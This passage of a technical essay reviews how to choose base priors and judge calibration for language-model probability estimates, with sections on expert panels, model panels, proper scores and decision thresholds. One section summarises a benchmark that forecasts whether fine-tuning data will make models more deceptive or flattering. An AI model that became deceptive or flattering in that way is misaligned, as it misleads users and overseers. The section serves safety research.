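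A perfectly consistent model's contributions would be about +0.7 and −3.3, the same distance apart as before, and a base prior of 5% would give a mean of 5%. PRISM does not ensure this consistency, so the user has to check the mean.

The remedy is to fit the base logit. Let sᵢ be the sum of the contributions for person i, N the number of people in a sample, and π the target prevalence. The user looks for the b that satisfies

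(1/N) Σ sigmoid(b + sᵢ) = π.

The mean estimate always rises with b, so only one value fits, and a computer can find it by trying values and narrowing the range. This is the intercept correction described earlier, applied to PRISM, and it needs only a sample of cases and a prevalence. We don't need to know the reference person's risk, because any starting value leads to the same fitted b.

The four stroke patients from the earlier example illustrate the calculation. Half of them had a stroke, so we first weight them to restore the stroke rate of 4.87%. A base prior of about 0.6% then makes their weighted mean estimate equal to 4.87%. This prior is six times the model's figure of 0.1% but less than an eighth of the stroke rate. In practice, the calculation would need a proper sample of patients.

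The sample and the prevalence must also describe the same population. In the earlier example of two towns, 2.8% of people in the younger town and 6.4% in the older one had the disease, but people of the same age had the same risk in both. Fitting estimates for the older town to the younger town's 2.8% would lower a 75-year-old's estimate from the correct 10% to about 4.4%. A hospital with only a national prevalence should therefore fit b on a national sample and use it for its own patients. This works if patients with the same factors have the same risk at the hospital as they do nationally.

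### Historical records

The best source for a base prior is a recent count of the same event in the population the estimates will cover. A hospital that wants to predict 30-day readmissions can count last year's. It needs no theory of why patients return, and it can easily calculate the count's sampling error. With 50 events among 1,000 patients, the true odds are probably within a factor of 1.3 of the observed odds. With 5 events among 100 patients, the factor is about 2.5.

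Public surveys cover many other events. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, used ten official sources on the US population, covering income, health, drug use, education, arrests and other subjects. Some of these sources contain individual records with weights that show how many Americans each person represents. A user can therefore calculate the rate for almost any group and draw a representative sample for fitting b.

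The main difficulty is choosing the group, or reference class. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a 45-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, has a body mass index of 29, and asks for her baseline probability of diabetes. The survey rate among women like her would be a reasonable estimate if nothing else were known, but using it as PRISM's base prior would count her age and weight twice. For fitting, the right reference class is the whole group from which the sample comes, and the contributions then distinguish its members. Narrow groups also contain few people, so their rates are less certain.

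A source can cover the right group but define the outcome differently from the question. For example, the share of people who have ever had a stroke is not the risk of having one next year. Two sources can also measure the same condition differently. NHANES, the US health and nutrition survey, includes physical exams, while another of the ten sources is a telephone survey, which can miss people who don't know they have diabetes. The two could therefore give different diabetes rates for the same population.

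PRISM's data sets show how a historical rate can mislead. In the income data, which come from the 1994 US census, 24.88% of people earned more than $50,000. Wages have risen a great deal since, so this share would be much too low today. The heart disease data combine several clinical data sets, and 55.28% of the patients have the disease. That rate might suit a clinic whose patients already have symptoms, but not the general public. Nan and colleagues describe these shares as stand-ins for the unknown prevalence where people would use the method.

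For one-off events, it can be so unclear which reference class to use that a historical rate adds little. In the tests of the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster described earlier, historical rates made almost no difference once the model could search for better data.

### Human experts

Experts are most useful when there are no relevant records, as with a new kind of cyberattack. The usual procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an estimate with reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds.

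The method is slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round study typically takes three to four months, and experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years.

Experts can also disagree widely. Lorenz and Fritz discuss a study in which two panels of security experts estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in developing malware with help from language models of different abilities. On average, the two panels' mean estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. If one panel said 30% and the other 46.6%, using the higher figure as the base prior would roughly double the odds of every case. There was no known answer to check the estimates against, so both panels could have been far off.

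The user then has to combine the estimates. *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) compares two methods. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result. For a yes-or-no event, this means averaging the log-odds. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, and they have equal weight, the linear pool is 10.5% and the logarithmic pool is 4.8%.

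Huang prefers logarithmic pooling because it gives the same answer whether the experts pool before or after they see new evidence. Suppose the two experts see a test result that multiplies the odds by 10:

| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 40% |
| Logarithmic | 33% | 33% |

This is convenient for PRISM, which adds evidence to a base logit in the same way. But it doesn't make 4.8% more accurate than 10.5%, and Huang's experiments, which are simple demonstrations with coins and a geyser, don't test accuracy. When the pooled estimates differ this much, the experts' disagreement is a bigger problem than the choice of formula.

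Published research can sometimes replace an expert panel. *Distribird* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents search the scientific literature, weight each source by relevance, and then fit a prior distribution to the results. The user can trace this prior back to published studies, which isn't possible when a model answers from memory.

### Panels of models in place of experts

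Lorenz and Fritz's Scalable Delphi replaces the human experts with a language model playing several roles. In its cybersecurity studies the panel has five members, including a malware analyst, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and reasons. When there is more than one round, another instance of the model summarizes the answers and the members revise their estimates. The final figure is usually the mean or median.

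The researchers measured accuracy on the three cybersecurity benchmarks described earlier. They hid one success rate at a time, showed the panel the others along with descriptions of the agents and tasks, and took the mean estimate from a single round. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
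| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Both models did much better than averaging the other agents' results, and the correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.91 to 0.98. The panels evidently used what they knew about the agents, because the correlation on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero when the researchers withheld the agents' names and descriptions. Averaging the remaining agents' rates would give roughly the same result, since leaving out an agent with a high rate lowers the average of the rest.

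This is good evidence that a model can estimate a missing rate when given closely related rates, but weaker evidence that it can produce a base prior from memory. An error of five percentage points also matters more for rare events. Mistaking 40% for 45% multiplies the odds by 1.2, while mistaking 5% for 10% more than doubles them.

In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by 5.0 points on average, less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from the same panel's by 12.8 points. On longer-term forecasts, the models sometimes disagreed with experts much more. For the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, while the human experts' median was 120 mm.

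Another comparison shows that a panel can easily estimate the wrong quantity. The briefing for a ransomware study gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who pay. Asked about the payment, four of the five members of each model panel started from the product of these figures, which is the average across all victims. After the researchers worded the question more precisely, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A user could make a similar mistake by asking a panel for "the risk of stroke" when PRISM needs the reference person's risk.

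Agreement within a model panel is also poor evidence that the estimate is right. On the ransomware questions, the same model's estimates in different roles differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by only 0.5 after the summary. Different models in the same role still differed by 4.4 points. The members' plausible ranges contained the true success rate only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Comparing different models before they see a summary therefore gives a better idea of the uncertainty.

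### The model's own figures in PRISM

Asking a model directly is much quicker. Nan and colleagues used averages of five answers as base priors, and the table compares these with the share of positive cases in each data set.

| Data set | Reference instance | Model's average | Share in the data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Man of 40 with no major risk factors | 0.1% | 4.87% |
| Income | Married salesperson of 40 with some college education | 35.4% | 24.88% |
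| Heart disease | Man of 53 without angina during exercise | 41.0% | 55.28% |
| Loan default | $20,000 over three years, with an income of $60,000 | 18.2% | – |

The last two columns measure different things, so a gap between them isn't necessarily an error by the model. The man in the stroke example is much healthier than average, so his risk should be lower. The salesperson is married, in mid-career and working full time, so a higher chance of a good income is plausible. Equal numbers wouldn't show that the model was right either. A proper test would compare the model's figure with outcomes among people like the reference instance, or check whether using that figure makes the mean estimate match the prevalence.

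For rare events, averaging the probabilities can also give one unusual answer too much influence. If four answers are 0.1% and the fifth is 1%, the average is 0.28%, almost three times the most common answer. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 0.16%.

Querying the model more times may not help much. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) asked models from Anthropic and Google how strongly various features affect an outcome, such as a house price. The errors were highly correlated (0.92 to 0.99) across repeated answers, reworded questions and the two companies' models, and averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. The models were estimating regression coefficients, which are closer to evidence weights than to base rates. Still, if errors in base rates are similarly correlated, PRISM's average of five answers will reduce random variation but leave most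 of the error.

### How much a model's estimate is worth

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OPENESTIMATE*, measured how many real observations a model's estimate was worth. They calculated 178 statistics from data on US health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes and a certain blood mercury level. Most were too specific for a model to have memorized. Each model gave a probability distribution for the true value, and the researchers compared the distribution's mean with an estimate from a few randomly chosen people, jobs or companies.

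They conclude that a model's prior is worth about five observations. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o4-mini. The last column compares the model's prior with a nearly uninformative one, each combined with the same observations.

| Data | Observations | Model's prior alone was closer | Prior with observations was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5 | 74% | 70% |
| Health | 30 | 38% | 50% |
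| Jobs | 5 | 37% | 71% |
| Jobs | 30 | 9% | 71% |
| Company finance | 5 | 51% | 70% |
| Company finance | 30 | 51% | 82% |

Five observations give little information about a base rate. If 5% of people have a disease, a group of five contains no cases 77% of the time. A hospital with even a few hundred past patients should therefore rely on its own count. The model's estimate was more useful when combined with a small sample, but on health data it no longer helped once there were 30 observations.

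One simple way to combine the two is therefore to treat the model's estimate as a few imaginary observations, as in the earlier coin example. Suppose a model estimates the prevalence at 2% and the user treats this as five imaginary patients, with 0.1 cases among them. If 4 of 60 real patients have the disease, the combined estimate is (0.1 + 4) / (5 + 60) = 6.3%, compared with 6.7% from the real patients alone. The figure of five is an average over varied statistics, many of them not percentages, so it's only a rough guide to how much weight the model's estimate should get.

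Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven newer models for 400 statistics on personality, health and jobs. The stronger models were much more accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 but around 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Making the models reason for longer did not consistently improve their estimates.

The models did worst on the US health survey. On questions about percentages, their median answer was 18.0% when the true median was 40.3%. Correcting that difference would triple the odds. They were closer to the truth than a constant answer of 50% in only 61% of these cases, compared with 89% for personality. Models can also overestimate health problems. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) reports that when four models answered a depression questionnaire as simulated patients, their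 scores were 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that the researchers could compare with national data. The direction of the error evidently depends on the subject and how the question is asked, so there is no general correction to apply.

Plečko and colleagues also conclude that models know real population statistics poorly. In one of their two methods, they ask a model questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and compare how often it answers "yes" with the share in a survey. This method could understate what the models know, since a model may describe a distribution correctly and still give the more likely answer every time, as in the earlier experiments with GPT-4o. Hobor and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the percentages directly.

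In a small test, web search made the estimates worse overall. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, though this could be chance. Most of the statistics were not published in the exact form of the question, so the models may have found similar but misleading figures. Search should help more with a standard prevalence that a health agency publishes.

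### Why the model's stated uncertainty is a poor guide

When Hobor and colleagues asked language models for 95% intervals, the intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. A narrow interval around a model's base prior is therefore no reason to trust that prior.

The researchers could correct the intervals with conformal prediction, which widens them according to the size of past errors. They describe the necessary widening as two to five times, but their formula adds that multiple of the original width to each side, so the total widening would be four to ten times the original width. The correction requires at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, so someone with no records can't use it. It also widens the interval without moving the estimate closer to the truth.

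Gong and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior*, found one cause of such narrow ranges. They asked GPT-4o to predict the correlation between two variables, such as temperature and ice cream sales, and to give a standard deviation. For 1,552 of 2,096 pairs (74%), the standard deviation was exactly 0.1. The model had apparently assumed a sample of 100 observations and reported only the random variation expected in a sample of that size (about 1/√100 = 0.1), leaving out its own uncertainty about the true correlation.

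The resulting 95% intervals contained the observed correlation 49.1% of the time. The researchers got better intervals by building a distribution from the token probabilities and smoothing it. Coverage rose to 59.9% with a standard rule for the amount of smoothing, and to 89.2% when they tuned the amount on 300 known correlations. Most of the improvement therefore came from real data, as it did with conformal prediction.

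Data can also determine how much weight to give the model's estimate. Zou and Liu ignored the models' stated uncertainty and set the weight according to how well the estimates fitted a small sample. A wrong estimate then did a quarter of the harm it did with a standard fixed weight. Even so, over 18 further prediction problems, starting from the model's estimates instead of zero clearly helped in six and hurt in four. Because a model's prior can make results worse, it shouldn't be the default choice.

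### Asking the model to find the base rate first

A user can ask the model to estimate its own base prior before it forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability, using four models and 100 questions about events in late 2024. The table shows the change in Brier score, with negative numbers indicating improvement.

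| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happened | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would happen | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Consider several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant in the main analysis, which accounts for the fact that forecasts on the same question, or from the same model, tend to have similar errors. The first two were significant in a simpler analysis, which treats every forecast as independent and so probably overstates the evidence. Asking for a base rate may help slightly, but the benefit disappeared when the researchers combined this instruction with step-by-step reasoning in a second study, which also included two early reasoning models.

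The Bayesian instruction made forecasts significantly worse in both analyses. It also moved them further from 50%, by 20 percentage points on average compared with 13 for the plain request. This would fit the overreaction to evidence in some of the earlier experiments, although Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models were only imitating the form of Bayesian reasoning. These models are old and couldn't search, so current ones may handle the instruction better.

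In all these prompts the model had to supply the base rate from memory, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of giving it a correct rate from records, and even weaker evidence about the effect of adding that rate outside the model.

### An order of preference

No study appears to compare records, experts and model queries as sources of the base prior on the same cases. The following ranking is therefore a judgement based on separate and partly indirect evidence.

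1. Use a recent count of the event among the people who will receive the estimates, and fit the base logit so that the mean estimate matches it. The count should use the same definition and time period as the prediction, and a few dozen events are enough for a useful figure.
2. If there is no local count, use published statistics for the most similar population. Fit the base logit on a sample from that population, and then apply it to the local cases if people with the same factors are likely to have the same risk in both places.
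3. If there are only a few local outcomes, combine them with a published rate. A model's estimate can take the place of the published rate, but it should count for no more than a handful of observations.
4. If the event is too new for any relevant records, ask several experts for independent estimates of the exact quantity. Their disagreement gives a minimum for the uncertainty.
5. If experts are too slow or expensive, ask more than one strong model, and give each of them any related rates that are known. The models' stated intervals are too narrow to use without correction.

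PRISM's fallback base prior of 50% is suitable only when about half the cases are likely to be positive. For a rare disease, it is a much worse guess than almost any model would make. If the base prior comes from experts or a model, the user should also calculate the estimates with the lowest and highest plausible base priors to show how much the results depend on that choice.

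## When a good ranking is enough and when the probability must be right

Finding a good base prior takes data or expert time, and is only worthwhile if someone uses the actual values of the probabilities, not just their order. Researchers who report only ranking measures can argue that many users just need to sort cases, as when a fraud team starts with the most suspicious claims. Users who need a cut-off can choose one later, when they know the costs. Researchers who insist on calibration reply that people also use probabilities to weigh costs, add up risks and compare different kinds of event, and that a ranking isn't enough for any of these.

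Few evaluations use measures that would reveal whether probabilities are too high or too low. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health. Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used the log score.

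### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C and prevents a loss L that the event would otherwise cause. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, while acting costs C. Acting is therefore cheaper when

C < pL, or p > C/L.

A treatment that costs £2,000 and prevents a loss of £10,000 is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 20%. If the treatment works only half the time, it prevents an average loss of £5,000 and the threshold rises to 40%.

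*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when this probability is above 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Two doctors can therefore agree on a patient's risk and reasonably disagree about surgery, so a probability is more useful to them than a yes or no.

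*On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that the rule also works with estimates that are only calibrated. If 30% of the patients with an estimate of 30% have the event, treating that group prevents an average loss of 0.3L per patient, even if their individual risks differ. But calibration alone doesn't make the decisions good. A forecaster who gives everyone the base rate is calibrated, but following the rule then means treating either everyone or nobody.

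*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that an error in the probability does harm only if it changes the action. If the threshold for acting is 20%, estimating a true risk of 60% as 90% does no harm, but estimating a true risk of 25% as 15% does, because it moves the estimate below the threshold.

### Treating above a threshold or filling a fixed number of places

The four patients in the earlier stroke example show how these two ways of selecting people differ. Suppose treatment costs 1 unit and would prevent a stroke that costs 5, so the threshold is 20%. Only the 82-year-old woman and the 68-year-old man had strokes.

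| Base prior | Treated above 20% | Total cost | Seen if there are two places | Expected strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Nobody | 10 | Woman of 82, man of 68 | 0.1 |
| 1% | Woman of 82, man of 68 | 2 | Woman of 82, man of 68 | 0.9 |
| 4.87% | Woman of 82, man of 68, woman of 52 | 3 | Woman of 82, man of 68 | 2.0 |

AUROC is 1 in every row, but the lowest prior leads to two untreated strokes and the highest leads to one unnecessary treatment. A clinic that can see only two patients would pick the same two with any of these priors, so it doesn't need to find the right prior.

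*Prioritising cardiovascular disease risk assessment to high risk individuals* presents eHEART, a model that uses primary care records to rank people for formal risk assessment. A wrong shared prior would not change the order in which they are invited.

Even a clinic with fixed places may need calibrated probabilities for related decisions. The ranking doesn't show whether the second place is worth its cost, or whether a third would be. The clinic also can't use it to compare patients at risk of different diseases. Suppose the 68-year-old is competing for one place with someone who has a 20% risk of an equally serious heart attack. His estimated stroke risk is 5.5% with the lowest prior, so the other patient would get the place, but 37% with the middle prior, so he would. A hospital with 1,000 patients like these four would expect about 33, 230 or 490 strokes, depending on the prior.

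Established medical scores have the same problem. *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease* compared two of them, QRISK2 and Framingham, in London. Both had an AUROC of 0.72 for men, but Framingham overestimated risk for African Caribbean men, while QRISK2 was closer. Both scores underestimated risk for European women and did so even more for South Asian women. QRISK2 predicted 73% of the observed risk for European women and 52% for South Asian women. Ranking everyone in a single list would therefore tend to place South Asian women too low, so even selection by rank can require the right overall level of predicted risk for each group.

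A threshold can also fail because the probability is for the wrong event. *Stroke risk in older British men* applied the usual British and American treatment thresholds, 10% and 7.5%, to the men's risk of any cardiovascular disease. This flagged 99% of the men who had strokes, but also 97 to 98% of those who did not. QRISK3 recalibrated for stroke, with a threshold of 9.6%, flagged 63% of the men who had strokes and 44% of those who did not.

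### Choosing the threshold later

A user can make good decisions with badly calibrated estimates by moving the threshold. If the correct log-odds are the model's log-odds plus b, then a threshold of t on the correct scale is the same as a threshold of t′ on the model's scale, where

logit(t′) = logit(t) − b.

Moving the stroke prior from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.31 to the log-odds of every estimate. A doctor who keeps the original estimates and treats patients above 2.4% would select the same patients as one who makes this correction and treats those above 20%.

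To find the 2.4%, however, the doctor has to know how far off the estimates are. One way to find it is to try different thresholds on past patients and keep the one with the best overall results. This requires knowing which patients had strokes, whereas an intercept correction requires only knowing how many did. Choosing the threshold later therefore only postpones the need for outside data. Flores, Schiff and colleagues likewise cite a proof that picking the best threshold for a poorly calibrated model is equivalent to recalibrating it.

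*Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that recalibration has to be done only once, because the same corrected probabilities work for every threshold. A fitted threshold has to be found again whenever the misclassification costs change, but it only needs to be right at one point on the probability scale, so it can work well even where a simple correction fits the rest of the scale badly.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares the two approaches for systems that either act automatically or ask a person to review the case. If a wrong action is ten times as bad as a review, the system should act only when its confidence is above 90%. For a model called Jev, this calculated threshold gave a loss of 0.248 per case, against 0.234 for a threshold fitted to known outcomes. When a wrong action was 100 times as bad as a review, the calculated threshold was much worse, at 3.04 against 1.28. For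 another model, Laya, the fitted threshold was worse, at 0.90 against 0.59, because it depended on a handful of errors. Neither method is reliably better when mistakes are rare and very harmful.

Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, show that which of two models is better can depend on how the user sets the threshold. Their model A ranks better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.67, but model B has the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.33. The table gives each model's average loss over all possible relative weights for the two kinds of error.

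| How the user sets the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 50% | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From the costs, taking the probabilities at face value | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By flagging a share of cases that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best point for each cost, using known outcomes | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Model B is better for someone who takes the probabilities at face value, and model A is better for someone who uses only the ranking. With the best thresholds, A's loss is less than half of B's. This strongly favors the model with the better ranking when outcomes are available to correct the level of its probabilities. The last row is optimistic, though, because the thresholds were chosen and tested on the same outcomes.

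In the third row, the loss depends only on AUROC and the base rate b:

loss = b(1 − b)(1 − 2 × AUROC) + 1/3.

With a base rate of 50%, this gives the table's values of 0.188 and 0.248.

The second row is close to the models' Brier scores because the Brier score is an average cost. If L is 1, the threshold equals the cost of acting, c. Missing an event then costs 1 − c more than acting would have, and acting needlessly costs c. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues double these costs, which gives the penalties used in the random-threshold method for auditing hidden probabilities. The average of the doubled costs over all thresholds is therefore the Brier score.

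This average includes thresholds that no doctor would use, so Flores, Schiff and colleagues propose averaging only over a plausible range. The choice of range can change the result. For the four stroke patients, the 4.87% prior has a better Brier score than the 1% prior, 0.07 against 0.19. Over thresholds from 5 to 40%, the 1% prior is better, with less than a third of the avoidable loss of the 4.87% prior.

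### Alignment Forecasting

A recent benchmark lets us check whether the methods that rank outcomes best also give the best-calibrated probabilities. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) study fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller data set. Some of these data sets make a model misbehave in ways that are hard to foresee. The forecaster sees a data set, a description of the model and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning on the data set will make that behaviour more common.

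To determine the outcomes, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per type of misbehaviour, before and after fine-tuning. A case counts as positive if the model chose the bad answer significantly more often after fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless data would usually cause. The test has 426 cases, all with data sets and models held out from training, and 95 of them (22%) are positive. Always forecasting 22% would therefore give a Brier score of 0.173.

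The researchers' own method uses four numbers: how often this misbehaviour emerged in earlier fine-tuning, how consistently the data push towards it, how broadly they push towards misbehaviour in general, and how often the model misbehaved beforehand. Language models read the data set and rate its influence. A logistic regression fitted to earlier outcomes then combines the four numbers into a probability.

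| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Past frequency of the misbehaviour alone | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| Inkling, an open model, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Inkling, trained on its own written reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, untrained | 0.553 | 0.190 |

The third measure is balanced accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no answers on a version of the test with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The regression scored 69.7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol without the four numbers scored 48.8%, about the same as guessing. The researchers chose the cut-off on separate labelled cases, so giving probabilities that are too high or too low overall doesn't necessarily lower this score.

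The regression did best on all three measures, but AUROC and the Brier score rank the methods below it differently. GPT-5.6 Sol, when given the four numbers, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression, and the difference is smaller than the standard error of the regression's AUROC. However, its Brier score was worse than that of predicting 22% for every case. A developer who can inspect only the ten most worrying data sets could use either method. Someone who wants to reject every data set with more than a 20% risk would do better to use the regression, or to recalibrate GPT-5.6 Sol first. The prompt described the rule for a positive case in words but left out the numerical cut-off, so the model had little chance of getting the overall level of its probabilities right.

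The past frequency of each type of misbehaviour has a respectable AUROC of 0.713 overall. But each type's frequency is the same for every data set, so the AUROC among cases of the same type is exactly 0.5. The past frequency can therefore help identify which types of misbehaviour are common, but not which data set is safest. A ranking measure is informative only if it is computed on the kind of list the user will sort.

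### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

The cost-loss rule assumes that someone takes the probability and applies the threshold. If the model makes the decision, a calibrated probability may not reliably predict what it will do. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four diagnosis tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. The tests used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, on 200 cases per task with five repeats each.

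In one conversation, the model gave the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another, it received the same facts and chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the patient's condition, then among patients with the same stated probability, its decisions should be unrelated to who was ill. If it diagnosed the condition more often in the patients who had it, the decisions must have used information missing from the probability. The researchers did not have to assume how bad each outcome would be to run this test.

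All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, by widely varying amounts. Adding the true diagnosis to the stated probability improved predictions of the model's decision by 22.8% for DeepSeek on fever and 16.4% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on heart disease. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on diabetes, the improvement was only 0.2%, which could be chance. Some of the effect probably comes from random variation. Repeated estimates for the same patient had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the probability stated in one conversation may differ from the one behind the decision in the other.

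The models' decisions usually moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They became more likely to choose "yes" over "no", with no significant exceptions in 15 of the 16 combinations. Deferring changed less consistently with the probability, with at least one significant exception in half the combinations. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant exceptions for any pair of choices.

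Recalibrating the probabilities by isotonic regression did not help, and the mismatch often grew. One likely reason is that isotonic regression merges neighbouring values and so discards detail. A new base prior wouldn't help either. It only converts each probability to a new value, so patients who shared a value before would still share one afterwards.

The stated probabilities were also inaccurate, typically differing from the true probabilities by about 22 percentage points for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and 34 for Llama. Recalibrating the probability and applying the threshold outside the model is therefore safer than letting the model decide. The experiment-selection test on EDB-Bio supports this, since an explicit calculation chose more informative first experiments than the models did when asked directly.

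### What an evaluation should report

If the evaluator knows exactly how people will use the estimates, it is best to measure that decision. For a fixed number of places, this can be the share of selected cases that are events. For a threshold t, Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit:

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × t / (1 − t),

where both shares are out of all cases. At 20%, the four stroke patients have a net benefit of 0 with the 0.1% prior, 0.50 with 1% and 0.44 with 4.87%. Treating everyone would give 0.38, so a perfect ranking with the lowest prior is worse than no model at all.

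The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Van Calster and colleagues warn against choosing it to maximize sensitivity plus specificity, which treats the two as equally important. Nan and colleagues used this method to choose the threshold for PRISM's best F1, so that score is weak evidence of how PRISM would perform in a clinic where missing a stroke is much worse than an unnecessary check.

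When the eventual use is uncertain, an evaluation should report at least the following:

- The prevalence in the test set and in the target population. For PRISM's stroke test these are 50% and 4.87%.
- The source of the base prior and the population it describes. If the evaluator fitted the prior to the test outcomes, the report should make that clear, because calibration will probably be worse on new cases.
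- A ranking measure such as AUROC, both overall and within any groups that users will sort separately.
- A proper score, such as the Brier score, next to the score of a constant forecast at the base rate. At a stroke rate of 4.87%, the constant forecast scores 0.046.
- A reliability diagram with the number of cases at each point. Users can then check the estimates near their own threshold, where errors are most likely to change a decision.
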